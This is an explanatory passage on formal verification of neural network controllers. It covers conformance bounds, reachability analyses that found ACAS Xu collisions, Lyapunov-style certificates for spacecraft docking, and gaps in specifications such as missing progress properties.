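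As an earlier check of the semantics, Attala and colleagues compared the network with the original angle controller in a model checker. The checker could not handle real numbers, so they gave it a version of the network with a limited set of values. The check showed that each controller refines the other, meaning they behave identically. The two cannot be identical over the real numbers, because the network returns exactly 0 for some inputs where the reference does not. Such differences disappear when the set of values is coarse enough, so the result supports the process model but does not bound the network's error.

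The network has five weights and biases, so it is also far too small to show how the method performs on realistic controllers. It is a single linear function on almost all of its input range, and the verifier has very few ReLU states to check.

### Chains of approximations

Engineers can refine a reference controller P into a controller Q and compare a network with Q instead. If the network conforms to Q within ε, it also conforms to P within ε. Attala and colleagues relied on this for the Segway. The state machine for the angle rule was originally inside the main controller, and they had to move it into a separate controller before the comparison.

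Attala points out that conformance is not transitive and concludes that it is unsuitable for comparing one network with another. Suppose one network stays within 0.085 of the reference, and engineers later train a smaller network that stays within 0.085 of the first. The smaller network may then differ from the reference by up to 0.17. The bounds add up, so a chain of comparisons still gives a guarantee. But after ten steps the permitted error would be 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the guarantee would rule out very little. Comparing each new network directly with the original reference avoids this buildup of error.

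Errors can grow faster when one component feeds another. Conformance compares two controllers on identical inputs, but a component that receives the network's output no longer gets the input the reference would have sent. If it multiplies that input by 10, an error of 0.085 becomes 0.85. If it switches modes at 0.5, the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 can change its behaviour completely. Attala therefore warns that conformance is not compositional in general, meaning that proofs about separate components do not automatically combine into a proof about the system. The Segway software does contain a switch, which stops the motors when the robot tilts too far, but it depends on the measured tilt, not on the network's output.

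### Small errors over time

The 2025 proof by Attala and colleagues nevertheless relies on one kind of composition, extending a result verified for a single cycle to endless repetition. This is valid for any given sequence of inputs because neither controller keeps state from earlier cycles and each network output stays within ε of the reference's output for the same input.

On a moving robot, however, the inputs depend on earlier outputs. If the network sends a slightly different command from the reference, the Segway tilts slightly differently and the next sensor readings change. Conformance guarantees that the network's next command is close to what the reference would send in this new position, but the robot may still end up far from where the reference would have taken it.

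Whether the difference stays small depends on how strongly the reference corrects the robot. Imagine that the tilt grows by 10% per cycle without control and that the reference subtracts 30% of the current tilt, which leaves 80%. If the network's correction is always off by 0.5° in the same direction, the tilt approaches

0.5° / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5°.

The robot leans a little but stays up. If the reference subtracts only 12%, leaving 98%, the same error leads to a lean of 0.5° / 0.02 = 25°, and a real Segway may well fall over before it leans that far. Both references balance the robot when they run without error, and both networks conform to their references within the same bound.

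The RoboChart model cannot distinguish these cases because it describes the software and not the robot's physics. A related notation can describe physical behaviour, but Attala and colleagues do not use it here. They do not prove that the Segway stays upright, and they leave the propagation of imprecision to future work.

### A network and its compressed version

The reference can also be another network. Engineers often compress a large network to save memory and computing power, and then want to know how much its behaviour has changed. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in a given set. Unlike conformance, this relation is symmetric, so neither network counts as the specification. It also compares only the functions the networks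 compute, not traces or refusals.

Xiang and Shao calculate ε instead of choosing it in advance. They merge the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both, runs them side by side and subtracts one output from the other in an added final layer. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged until the other has finished. Any method that bounds a network's outputs can then be applied to the merged network to bound the difference between the two original outputs.

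The same construction could simplify the Segway proof. The angle rule is linear, so a single linear layer can compute it. A merged network would return the error directly, and a verifier could then bound that error over the whole input range at once, without 10,000 boxes.

Xiang and Shao speed up verification of the ACAS Xu networks by verifying a smaller, compressed network and transferring the result to the original. Let ε be the most that the two networks' outputs can differ, and suppose an output must not exceed 1 and never exceeds 0.9 in the compressed network. If ε is 0.05, the output never exceeds 0.95 in the original, so the original is safe. If ε is 0.2, the output might reach 1.1, so the result is inconclusive even though the compressed network is safe. For a property about which advisory scores lowest, the required margin is between two scores. If "clear of conflict" scores more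 than 2ε above some other advisory in the compressed network, it cannot have the lowest score in the original.

An "unsafe" verdict on the compressed network is much harder to transfer to the original. If the compressed network's output reaches 1.03 for some input and ε is 0.05, the original's output for that input could be anywhere between 0.98 and 1.08. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the original is unsafe, unless the compressed network breaks the limit by more than ε. If the verifier supplies the input that caused the violation, engineers can run the original network on it, and a violation proves that the original is unsafe. If the original passes, it may still fail on another input, so they have to verify it directly or try again with a less compressed network.

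## From single decisions to the running system

Input–output properties and conformance bounds both concern a single evaluation of a network. An aircraft encounter involves dozens of evaluations, and each advisory changes the inputs to the next evaluation. A series of individually acceptable decisions can therefore lead to a collision.

Suppose a property required a controller to advise a turn in every head-on encounter within 40,000 feet. Two aircraft that far apart at the same height, each approaching at 1,000 feet per second, meet in 20 seconds. If the controller advises weak left throughout, its aircraft moves about 5,100 feet to the side in that time. A controller that alternates between weak left and weak right every second also satisfies the property, because it always advises a turn. But its aircraft's heading keeps returning to where it started, so the aircraft moves only about 260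 feet to the side and the two aircraft have a near mid-air collision.

To rule out such sequences, a verifier has to combine the network with a plant model and follow the closed loop from one decision to the next. It can work forwards from the initial states or backwards from the unsafe ones.

### Forward and backward reachability

Forward reachability starts from the set of all initial states and repeatedly computes every state the system could be in one decision later. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many decisions as the analysis covers. If the sets also stop changing, the system is safe forever.

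In the earlier toy car example, the controller sets the car's velocity every half second and must keep its position p above zero. With the network v = −max(0, p − 1), the car stays where it is if p is at most 1, and otherwise moves to 0.5p + 0.5 over the next half second. If it starts between 2 and 4, it is between 1.5 and 2.5 after one decision and between 1.25 and 1.75 after two.

Tools rarely compute these sets exactly. A simple tool might record only that p lies between 2 and 4 and v between −3 and −1, without recording which velocity belongs to which position. It would then compute that the next position lies between 0.5 and 3.5, and the one after that between −0.75 and 3.5. The negative positions are a false alarm, because the real car never gets below 1. The tool can avoid it by splitting the positions into cells of width 1 and applying the same method to each cell. The cell from 3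 to 4 then leads only to the cells between 1 and 3, and the cell from 1 to 2 leads only to the cells between 0 and 2. After two decisions, the set of reachable cells stops changing. It never includes a position of zero or less, so the car is safe forever.

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and computes which states could lead to them. In the earlier example, the second network, v = −3 × max(0, p − 1), takes the car to zero or below from any position of 3 or more. No position below 3 leads to one of 3 or more, so the search ends there. This shows that the car crosses zero exactly when it starts at 3 or more, and the method doesn't require choosing a set of initial states first.

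A network is much harder to invert than to run. Both toy networks return a velocity of 0 for every position up to 1, so that output alone gives little information about the input. For larger networks, the set of inputs that lead to a given output can be very complicated.

### Collisions in the original ACAS Xu networks

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) avoids inverting the network by rounding the state to a grid before each decision. The coarsest grid has steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5° in heading. All states in a grid cell receive the same advisory, so running the network once is enough to determine it.

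Their plant model is idealised in the system's favour. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the sensors are perfect. The system's own aircraft also flies at constant speed, follows every advisory exactly and at once, and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". Bak and Tran argue that the system should be safe at least under these conditions. An encounter starts when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

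The search begins with 1,267,200 cases that cover every possible collision. Each case fixes a grid cell, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were losing vertical separation or already at the same height. The algorithm moves both aircraft back one second under the last advisory. This step is exact because the equations of motion are linear for a fixed turn rate.

The aircraft can have come from one of these earlier states only if the system gave that advisory there. The network in use depends on the advisory before that one, so the algorithm tries all five. It runs each network on every grid cell that the earlier states touch, keeps the cells where the output matches the advisory, and repeats from there. A branch ends when no cells are left. If a branch reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the rounded system can reach a collision.

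The original system might still avoid this collision, since it does not round its inputs. Bak and Tran therefore replay each collision without rounding and refine the grid if the aircraft miss each other. They prove that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or shows that the rounded one is safe.

The first collisions in the original networks took less than a minute to find. The table lists the four that Bak and Tran describe in detail. The last column is calculated from the starting positions and speeds.

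| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened | If neither aircraft had turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Turned right as soon as the intruder was in range; 309 ft apart after 58 s | Closest distance about 490 ft |
| 114 | 1,100 | Turned back into the intruder's path; 254 ft apart after 61 s | Closest distance about 4,300 ft |
| 964 | 1,198 | Turned right for 70 s; 498.5 ft apart when vertical separation ran out | About 56,000 ft apart at that moment |
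| 111 | 390 | Switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the end; under 500 ft apart after 159 s | Closest distance under 100 ft |

In the first and last encounters, the aircraft were already on course for a near mid-air collision and the system failed to prevent it. In each of the other two, the system caused the near mid-air collision. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems, which compares the number of collisions in many simulations with and without the system, can hide such cases because a system can prevent far more collisions than it causes.

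In the last encounter, the network switched to strong right when the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. This probably happened because the two angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and nothing forces the network to produce similar outputs for both.

Random simulation would have missed most of this variety. When the aircraft started at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. Even in 150 million encounters, no collision involved an ownship speed above 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average fell to 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters.

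Since most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They used a finer grid, checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, and proved the rounded system safe in that range. They found the table's third collision between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

The proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, and leaves open whether the original networks are safe at these speeds. It also considers the aircraft's positions only once a second. If two aircraft each fly at 1,200 feet per second and meet head-on, they cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to the moments in between. Checking once a second doesn't cast doubt on the collisions,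 because a replay that ends with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other is a collision however often their positions are checked.

### The ten properties and the collisions

The open-loop properties that Katz and colleagues had proved for these networks hold at every step of the colliding runs. These properties are therefore not enough to prevent collisions, even with a cooperative intruder and perfect sensors.

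Bak and Tran do not report checking the properties along these runs, but the aircraft speeds show that the four properties covering nearly all the networks never applied. Properties 1, 2 and 4 concern slower intruders, and in all four encounters the intruder is faster. Property 3 requires an own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and the highest in the four encounters was 964. Networks that satisfied all four properties could therefore have produced the same collisions. The other six properties cover one network each, and some may have applied at certain steps.

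All ten properties could be true despite the collisions, and checks of single decisions may still be able to establish safety. Envelope proofs also check one evaluation at a time, but their permitted sets come from a plant model and an invariant. Katz and colleagues' properties instead describe sensible advice in selected encounters.

### Following every possible advisory

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties sanity checks. They used forward reachability to prove two similar systems safe without rounding the inputs. Both are simplified, publicly available imitations of early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, while HorizontalCAS advises turns.

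The method divides the state space into cells, as in the toy example. For each cell, a network verifier finds every advisory the network gives inside it. If the network gives "climb" in one corner and "descend" in another, the analysis treats either advisory as possible from every point in the cell and follows both. The network gives only one advisory in each state, so the analysis introduces all of this branching. The branching makes the proof harder, but a successful proof covers the real network because the real sequence of advisories is always one of the branches.

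The pilot adds a second source of branching. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a range of accelerations for each advisory and widened it until the proof failed. For VerticalCAS, with an intruder in level flight, the results were as follows:

| Acceleration when told to climb (ft/s²) | Acceleration under "clear of conflict" (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation runs out | Proved safe |
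|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | −3 to 3 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 10.2 to 14.2 | −5 to 5 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 8.2 to 16.2 | −7 to 7 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 7.2 to 17.2 | −8 to 8 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6.2 to 18.2 | −9 to 9 | 12 ft | No |

A near mid-air collision requires a vertical separation of less than 100 feet. The proof in the last row failed, but the branch that leads to a near mid-air collision may exist only in the analysis, so the failure does not show that one can happen.

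The designers of VerticalCAS assumed that pilots told to climb accelerate at between 8.33 and 16.2 ft/s², a range the third row covers. But they also assumed that pilots under "clear of conflict" may accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, which no row covers. For this advisory, which leaves pilots the most freedom, the proof therefore has to assume tighter limits on acceleration than the designers did.

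HorizontalCAS has a much smaller margin. Julian and Kochenderfer proved it safe for fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, provided that the intruder never turns and the pilot follows every turn rate exactly and flies straight under "clear of conflict". Under these conditions, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed when the turn rates were loosened even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to alert more readily, and the proof held with deviations of 0.2° per second, but alerts became more frequent. They could not prove safety for aircraft of equal speed.

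VerticalCAS can also reach many near mid-air collisions if pilots may take up to three seconds to respond. The pilot may still be climbing on an old advisory when the system advises a descent, and by the time the pilot descends, the system may have reversed its advisory again. After Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule allowing only one reversal per encounter, the proof succeeded. The proof for HorizontalCAS, with position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, failed because many cells permitted both strong left and strong right, whatever the previous advisory. The analysis then had to allow for an aircraft that keeps reversing its turn, much like the one at the start of this section.

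The same method can identify states where the choice of advisory does not matter for safety. Julian and Kochenderfer removed a region around the aircraft from the initial states of HorizontalCAS and checked whether the networks could still keep away every intruder that started outside it. They could if the region was big enough to give the aircraft 24 seconds of straight flight before an intruder came within 2,000 feet, but the proof failed for 20 seconds. A specification could therefore leave open which advisory to give outside the larger region. This would help when there are several intruders and the system has to ignore one for a while.

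With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, while the HorizontalCAS analysis, which uses branching, took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran's rounding method also finds real collisions, which the cell method is poorly suited to do. But the HorizontalCAS proof applies to the original networks rather than a rounded version.

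### All paths and some path

A plant model is nondeterministic if the same action in the same state can lead to several next states, for example because pilots respond differently or the wind varies. The closed loop then has many possible runs, or paths, from each initial state, and a requirement has to specify whether it applies to all of them or only some.

A robot starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid of icy tiles and should reach the bottom right corner. The top right and bottom left tiles are holes. When the robot tries to move in one direction, it may slide that way or to either side, but never backwards. If a slide would take it off the grid, it stays where it is.

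A careful controller always steers the robot directly away from a hole on a neighbouring tile. From the top middle tile, it steers left so that the robot cannot slide into the hole on its right. If it steers down from the start and right from the centre, the robot avoids the holes on all paths and reaches the goal on some path. The shortest path to the goal takes four moves. The robot does not reach the goal on all paths, because the ice may keep pushing it against the left edge so that it never leaves the first tile.

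If the environment makes the open choices, safety has to hold on all paths. A proof that some path is safe would only show that the robot stays safe if the environment happens to make the right choices. Searching for a single unsafe path is still useful for finding faults, because a system is unsafe exactly if some path leads to an unsafe state.

### What an algorithm can decide

No algorithm can decide, for every neural controller and plant, whether the closed loop eventually reaches a given set of states. This is true even if the plant is deterministic and both it and the network are piecewise linear, meaning linear on each of finitely many regions.

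The proof builds a closed loop that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Two numbers in the state store the symbols to the left and right of the current one as digits, nearest first. Suppose they are 0.12 and 0.21. To write a 1 and move right, the system changes the left number to (1 + 0.12) × 0.1 = 0.112. It then takes the first digit of the right number, 2, as the new current symbol and changes the right number to 0.21 × 10 − 2 = 0.1. Every step is piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can perform it. An algorithm that could decide what such a loop eventually reaches could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

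The construction requires numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer has finitely many states, so the question is decidable for it in principle, but there are far too many states to check. The undecidability result doesn't contradict the unlimited-time proofs for VerticalCAS or those based on envelopes, because it rules out a method that gives an answer for every system, and the methods used in those proofs sometimes give none.

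Limiting a requirement to a fixed number of decisions makes it decidable, as long as the network and plant are piecewise linear and each action has finitely many outcomes. A verifier can then encode one copy of the network and plant for each decision and pass the resulting constraints to a solver. If each action has three possible outcomes, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths of ten decisions. Ten copies are enough to refute "safe on all paths", because the solver needs to find only one bad path, but refuting "safe on some path" requires showing that every path is bad, so the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

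Checking bounded safety on all paths is coNP-complete, as is proving an input–output property of a single ReLU network. Checking requirements that mix "all paths" and "some path" is PSPACE-hard, and the known general method may need exponentially large sets of constraints.

Limiting the outcomes also narrows what a proof covers. If a pilot may accelerate at any rate between a quarter and a third of gravity, a model with three outcomes might include only the two extremes and the midpoint. A proof for this model does not automatically cover the other accelerations in that range, whereas the ranges that Julian and Kochenderfer use include all of them.

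### Searching from both ends

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine the two directions in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. They search forwards from the initial states for most of the time horizon and backwards from the unsafe or goal states for the rest, then compare the results where the searches meet.

With disturbances, the backward search has to distinguish states that may lead to a target from those that must. Suppose a gust can shift the toy car by up to 0.1 at each step. With the second network, a car at a position p beyond 1 then moves to 1.5 − 0.5p, plus or minus 0.1. From 2.8 up to 3.2, the car may cross zero, depending on the gust. From 3.2 onwards, it must cross zero whatever the gust.

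Proving that a system avoids unsafe states requires showing that the forward set contains no state that may lead to them. Proving that it reaches a goal requires showing that every state in the forward set must lead there. Both proofs remain valid if the set of states that may lead to unsafe ones is overestimated and the set of states that must lead to the goal is underestimated.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the method on three systems from the ARCH competition's benchmark suite, with small, medium and large networks for each. The times below are for the large networks.

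| System | Forward search only (s) | Combined search, reaching the goal (s) | Combined search, avoiding unsafe states (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Simplified car | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft attitude | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

A single forward search answers both questions, while the combined method needs a separate run for each. Even so, the combined method is more than three times as fast overall for the car. For the aircraft, it takes about twice as long, although it would be faster if only safety were checked. For the cart, the backward search takes more time than it saves.

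The improvement for the car came from replacing just the last three of 50 steps with a backward search. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split by hand and leave automating that choice to future work. The proofs cover only each system's horizon, which ranges from 10 to 50 steps.

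## Requirements the specification never states

A car that stays parked 20 m from the stop line never crosses the line, exceeds a speed limit or brakes too sharply, so a specification that forbids all three would still allow it. Training can produce similar controllers. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes to dock a spacecraft while keeping to a speed limit, and simulated 4,000 approaches with each. A network with two layers of four neurons kept to the limit in every run but docked in only 10% of them. One with two layers of eight neurons always docked but kept to the limit in only 11% of its runs.

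### Safety and progress

The speed limit is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Docking is a progress property, which requires that something wanted eventually happens. A finite recording can prove that a run violated a safety property, because the violation happens at a particular moment. A run violates a progress property only if it continues forever without the wanted event. A finite recording of the parked car can't prove this, because the car might set off later.

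If the plant can stay in its current state and that state is safe, a controller that keeps it there satisfies every requirement of the form "never enter a bad state". To rule out a controller that leaves the car parked, the designer could add a progress property such as "the car eventually comes within 1 m of the line".

That property still permits a car to creep forward at 1 mm per second, which takes more than five hours from 20 m. A one-minute deadline would exclude this and turn the requirement into a safety property, because a one-minute recording could prove a violation. A verifier could check it by following the closed loop over that minute. "Eventually" is more useful when nobody can name a sensible deadline, or when the deadline is too many decisions away for the verifier to follow each one.

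### Proving arrival

Proofs of progress usually rely on a quantity that falls until the system reaches its goal. Computer scientists use ranking functions to prove that programs stop, and control engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that systems settle at an equilibrium. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls such functions certificates, because finding one is enough to prove the property.

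The quantity must fall by at least some fixed positive amount at every decision outside the goal. In the earlier toy example, the network v = −max(0, p − 1) halves the car's distance to position 1 at every decision. From position 4, the distance goes from 3 to 1.5, then to 0.75, and never reaches 0. But if the goal is any positive position up to 1.1, the distance falls by more than 0.05 at every decision outside the goal. It only has to fall from 3 to 0.1, so the car must arrive within 58 decisions, and it in fact arrives in five.

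Mandal and colleagues combine progress and safety in a reach-while-avoid certificate. This is a function V of the state, with a lower bound, that meets three conditions for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

- V is at most β in every initial state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the goal where V is at most β, the controller's next decision lowers V by at least ε.

V starts at or below β and keeps decreasing until the system reaches the goal, so the system cannot enter an unsafe state on the way. Since V cannot decrease forever, the system must reach the goal.

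Suppose the toy car starts at a position from 2 to 4, and positions of 0 and below are unsafe. Let V be p − 1 at positive positions and 10 at unsafe ones, with β = 3, α = 10 and ε = 0.05. The network above meets all three conditions. The steeper network from the earlier example takes the car from 4 to −0.5, which raises V from 3 to 10 and breaks the third condition. A network that never moves the car also breaks it, because V stays the same.

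### Docking a spacecraft

In the docking task, a 12 kg spacecraft must reach a square with 0.7 m sides around another craft. Its thrusters push with up to 1 newton in each of two directions. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s at the target and rises by about 0.002 m/s per metre of distance.

Distance to the target does not work as a ranking function on its own, because a craft may have to move away before it can turn round. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, therefore proved a weaker property, that after some number of steps either the distance or the speed has fallen. They proved it for positions up to 25 m from the target in each direction, and never needed more than 12 steps. The property rules out a craft that stops permanently away from the target, because neither its distance nor its speed could then fall. It does not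 prove that the craft arrives, because the craft could follow a long loop forever, slowing down on the way out and getting closer on the way back.

The researchers' original network, with 256 neurons in each of two layers, failed this check. In one counterexample, the craft moved away from the target for many steps before heading towards it, which would not necessarily prevent docking. They then trained a smaller network with rewards that favoured a direct approach, which the docking task does not require, and this network passed.

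Dividing the state space into cells and following every possible move between them kept producing cycles, even with smaller cells. Extra branches in such an analysis break a safety proof only if they lead to an unsafe state, but a single false cycle makes a progress proof fail.

The reach-while-avoid certificates did prove both arrival and compliance with the speed limit. A single certificate worked only for starting positions within 3 m of the target in each direction. For larger regions, Mandal and colleagues trained a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first controller guides the craft to the target from nearby, and each later controller starts further out and guides the craft into the region covered by the previous certificate. A chain of five covered starting positions within 11 m of the target in each direction and took about 5.7 hours to train and verify.

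The original task starts up to 150 m away. Each controller has only two layers of 20 neurons, and the model is two-dimensional. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe the result as state of the art but say it also shows the limits of current methods, which can handle only small observation and action spaces and fairly simple dynamics.

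The proof also barely limits the arrival time. Each decision has to lower the certificate's value by at least 10⁻⁷. If those values ranged from 1 down to −10, the proof would guarantee arrival only within 110 million decisions. In the simulations, craft controlled by networks with at least 16 neurons per layer arrived in 50 to 59 steps on average.

### Eleven requirements for a rolling mill

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi et al., 2026) gives an example of a specification with no progress property. Its controllers are Python programs written by a language model, not neural networks, so a solver can work on the code directly. The problem of missing requirements is the same.

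The programs control a simulated mill that thins a hot steel slab over up to 25 passes. For each pass, a program sets how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Siboni and colleagues wrote 11 specifications and checked them on 174 programs. They used the solver Z3 to try to prove some of the specifications for all valid inputs, and ran tests on 207 inputs to check what Z3 could not settle. The table leaves out the specification that the same input must always give the same output, which no program violated in the tests.

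| Specification | Proved | Refuted | Left to tests | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never thins the slab below the target | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Respects the mill's limit per pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Never chooses a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Removes more from a thicker slab | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| 5. Waits longer if the steel's grains are smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
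| 6. Rolls more slowly under higher force | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| 7. Reduction responds to thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| 8. Waiting time responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| 9. Rolling speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| 11. Small input changes cause no jumps in output | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

The safety proofs in the first three rows reveal little about the individual programs. Before each pass, the simulator gives the program a list of allowed reductions, and Z3 proved that every reduction on this list meets the three safety specifications. Z3 could not analyze how any of the programs picks a reduction from the list, so it proved nothing about specification 4. Tests checked whether each program keeps to the list, and the simulator enforces the list anyway.

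Specifications 7 to 9 are meant to rule out constant controllers. A program that always rolls at the same speed satisfies specification 6, because its speed never rises with the force. Specification 9 requires that at least two inputs lead to different speeds, and 92 programs showed no such difference in the tests. But a single difference is enough to pass. For example, a program that chooses a reduction of 0 for thin slabs and 0.5 mm for thick ones satisfies specification 7, but it never rolls anything, because the simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm.

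The best program in the search had a similar fault. Siboni and colleagues gave it a 100 mm slab with a target of 2 mm, and it reached 5.400015 mm. It was supposed to remove the rest in one pass if the simulator allowed that much, but 3.400015 mm remained and the limit was 3.4 mm. The program fell back on another rule and requested 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignored. The slab stayed the same, so the program repeated the request until the run ended. The program failed to finish in 5 of 42 tests outside the conditions used in the search, without violating any of the three safety specifications.

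Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a rule that the program must remove at least 1 mm if at least 1 mm remains and the simulator allows it. This makes thickness a ranking function, although the rule covers only single decisions. The rule would have caught the fault, but it still permits 98 passes to get from 100 mm to 2 mm, when the mill allows 25. A program could also leave half a millimetre that the simulator will not remove.

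### Changing the specification or the controller

One way to reveal omissions before a system runs is to change the specification and check whether the verifier's answer changes too. For the stop line, an engineer could replace "the car never crosses the line" with a contradiction such as "the distance is both positive and negative". If the answer is still yes, the property holds vacuously, perhaps because a sign error left no initial states. The engineer could also delete the condition that the car has enough room to stop. The answer should then change to no, because the specification would include cars that start 8 m away at 10 m/s, which is too close to stop. If it stays yes, the proof doesn't use the condition.

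Another useful change is to move the line. If a car starts 20 m from the line at 10 m/s and immediately brakes fully, it stops 10 m short. It would still meet the requirement if the line were 10 m closer. The requirement does not make the car stop this early, so it is worth asking whether the car should go further.

The other kind of test measures coverage by changing the controller. If the changed controller still passes, the specification does not cover the behavior that changed. The table applies this test to a controller that normally drives up to the line and stops within 1 m of it.

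| Change to the controller | "Never crosses the line" | With "eventually comes within 1 m" added |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at 1 m/s² when 16 m away at 10 m/s | Fails, by 15 cm | Fails |
| Brakes fully in every state | Passes | Fails |
| Alternates between permitted acceleration and braking on the way | Passes | Passes |
| Accelerates when 8 m away at 10 m/s | Passes | Passes |

The last two changes pass both versions, so the specification covers neither comfort nor what happens once the car can no longer stop. An engineer has to decide whether to leave these unspecified. The constant-score network that passed most of the ACAS Xu properties tested those properties in the same way. But such tests find an omission only when one of the changes exposes it, and small random changes to a network's weights are unlikely to produce a controller that always brakes.

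Changing the controller can also expose faults in the verification tool. Siboni and colleagues discovered that their check of specification 5 had compared a fixed formula with itself, so it "proved" the property for all 174 programs and would have done so for any other. After they corrected it, the number of proofs fell to 98. For the best program, their check of specification 4 treated the reduction as a constant 0, which led to the false conclusion that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. With a target of 5 mm, the program's reduction actually falls from 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm to 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. A program written to violate each specification would have revealed both faults.

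### When an assumption fails

Many specifications have the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". If the assumption is false, the specification is satisfied whatever the controller does. On a road where the car cannot brake at 5 m/s², the stop-line specification permits full acceleration across the line.

An assumption in a specification is a bigger problem if the controller can make it false. Suppose the specification is "if the brakes always stay cool, the car never crosses the line". A controller could satisfy it by crossing the line and overheating the brakes afterwards. The designer can prevent this by requiring the guarantee to hold until the assumption first fails, but the specification still doesn't constrain the controller after the brakes overheat.

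Best-effort synthesis, a method for constructing controllers automatically, compares controllers over a range of environments. One controller dominates another if it meets the requirement in every environment where the other does, and in at least one more. A best-effort controller is one that no other controller dominates. If some controller can meet the requirement in every environment, the best-effort controllers are exactly those that do.

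For the stop line, the designer could consider roads on which full braking slows the car at 3 to 8 m/s². If the car is 16 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s, braking fully at once keeps it behind the line on any road that allows at least 3.125 m/s². Accelerating at 0.87 m/s² for half a second before braking works only if the road allows at least about 5 m/s². Both choices satisfy the original specification, but the first dominates the second. At 8 m and the same speed, immediate full braking still works on roads that allow at least 6.25 m/s², while accelerating first works on none of the roads considered.

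The result depends on which environments the designer includes. If every road allows exactly 5 m/s² of braking, a car at 8 m crosses the line whatever the controller does, so no choice dominates another. Full acceleration then counts as best effort, although the car crosses at 11.5 m/s instead of the 4.5 m/s it would reach under full braking. The slower crossing would count as better only if the requirement included speed. Best effort also favours excessive caution if the requirement contains only safety properties, since no controller can dominate one that never moves a parked car.

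A runtime check, like the "if" in a specification, can leave behavior unconstrained when its assumption fails. In their study of highway driving, Prebet and colleagues used a shield, which replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. The standard version checks actions only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this version would have been inactive in most states, so they changed it to check whenever the current state was inside the model's invariant. They also had to widen the invariant's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range.

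### Mismatches between a specification and a simulator

The highway study was a response to a challenge for ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference. The organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator and trained networks. Prebet and colleagues had to write down exactly what each action does and how other cars may behave for their proof, which exposed several differences between the specification and the simulator. Two, the conflicting meanings of "brake" and the crashes caused by coarse time steps, came up earlier.

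The simulator also always provided the maximum braking strength instead of the guaranteed minimum, so the network could learn to rely on brakes that a real car might not have. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator started runs from only a small part of the states that the specification allows. They tested their first network behind a car that braked hard, which had rarely happened in training, and limited the network's own brakes to the guaranteed minimum. Every run started in a state where a crash was avoidable, but the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the shield and never crashed with it.

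The paper also warns that the simulator's acceleration limits are easy to set incorrectly. The simulator should be given the lowest and highest acceleration, but it also accepts a list of actions and silently uses only the first two entries as limits. If someone entered braking, constant speed and acceleration in that order, the available actions would range only from full braking to constant speed. The car could never speed up, and no collision check would reveal the mistake.

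### Requirements that nobody has expressed

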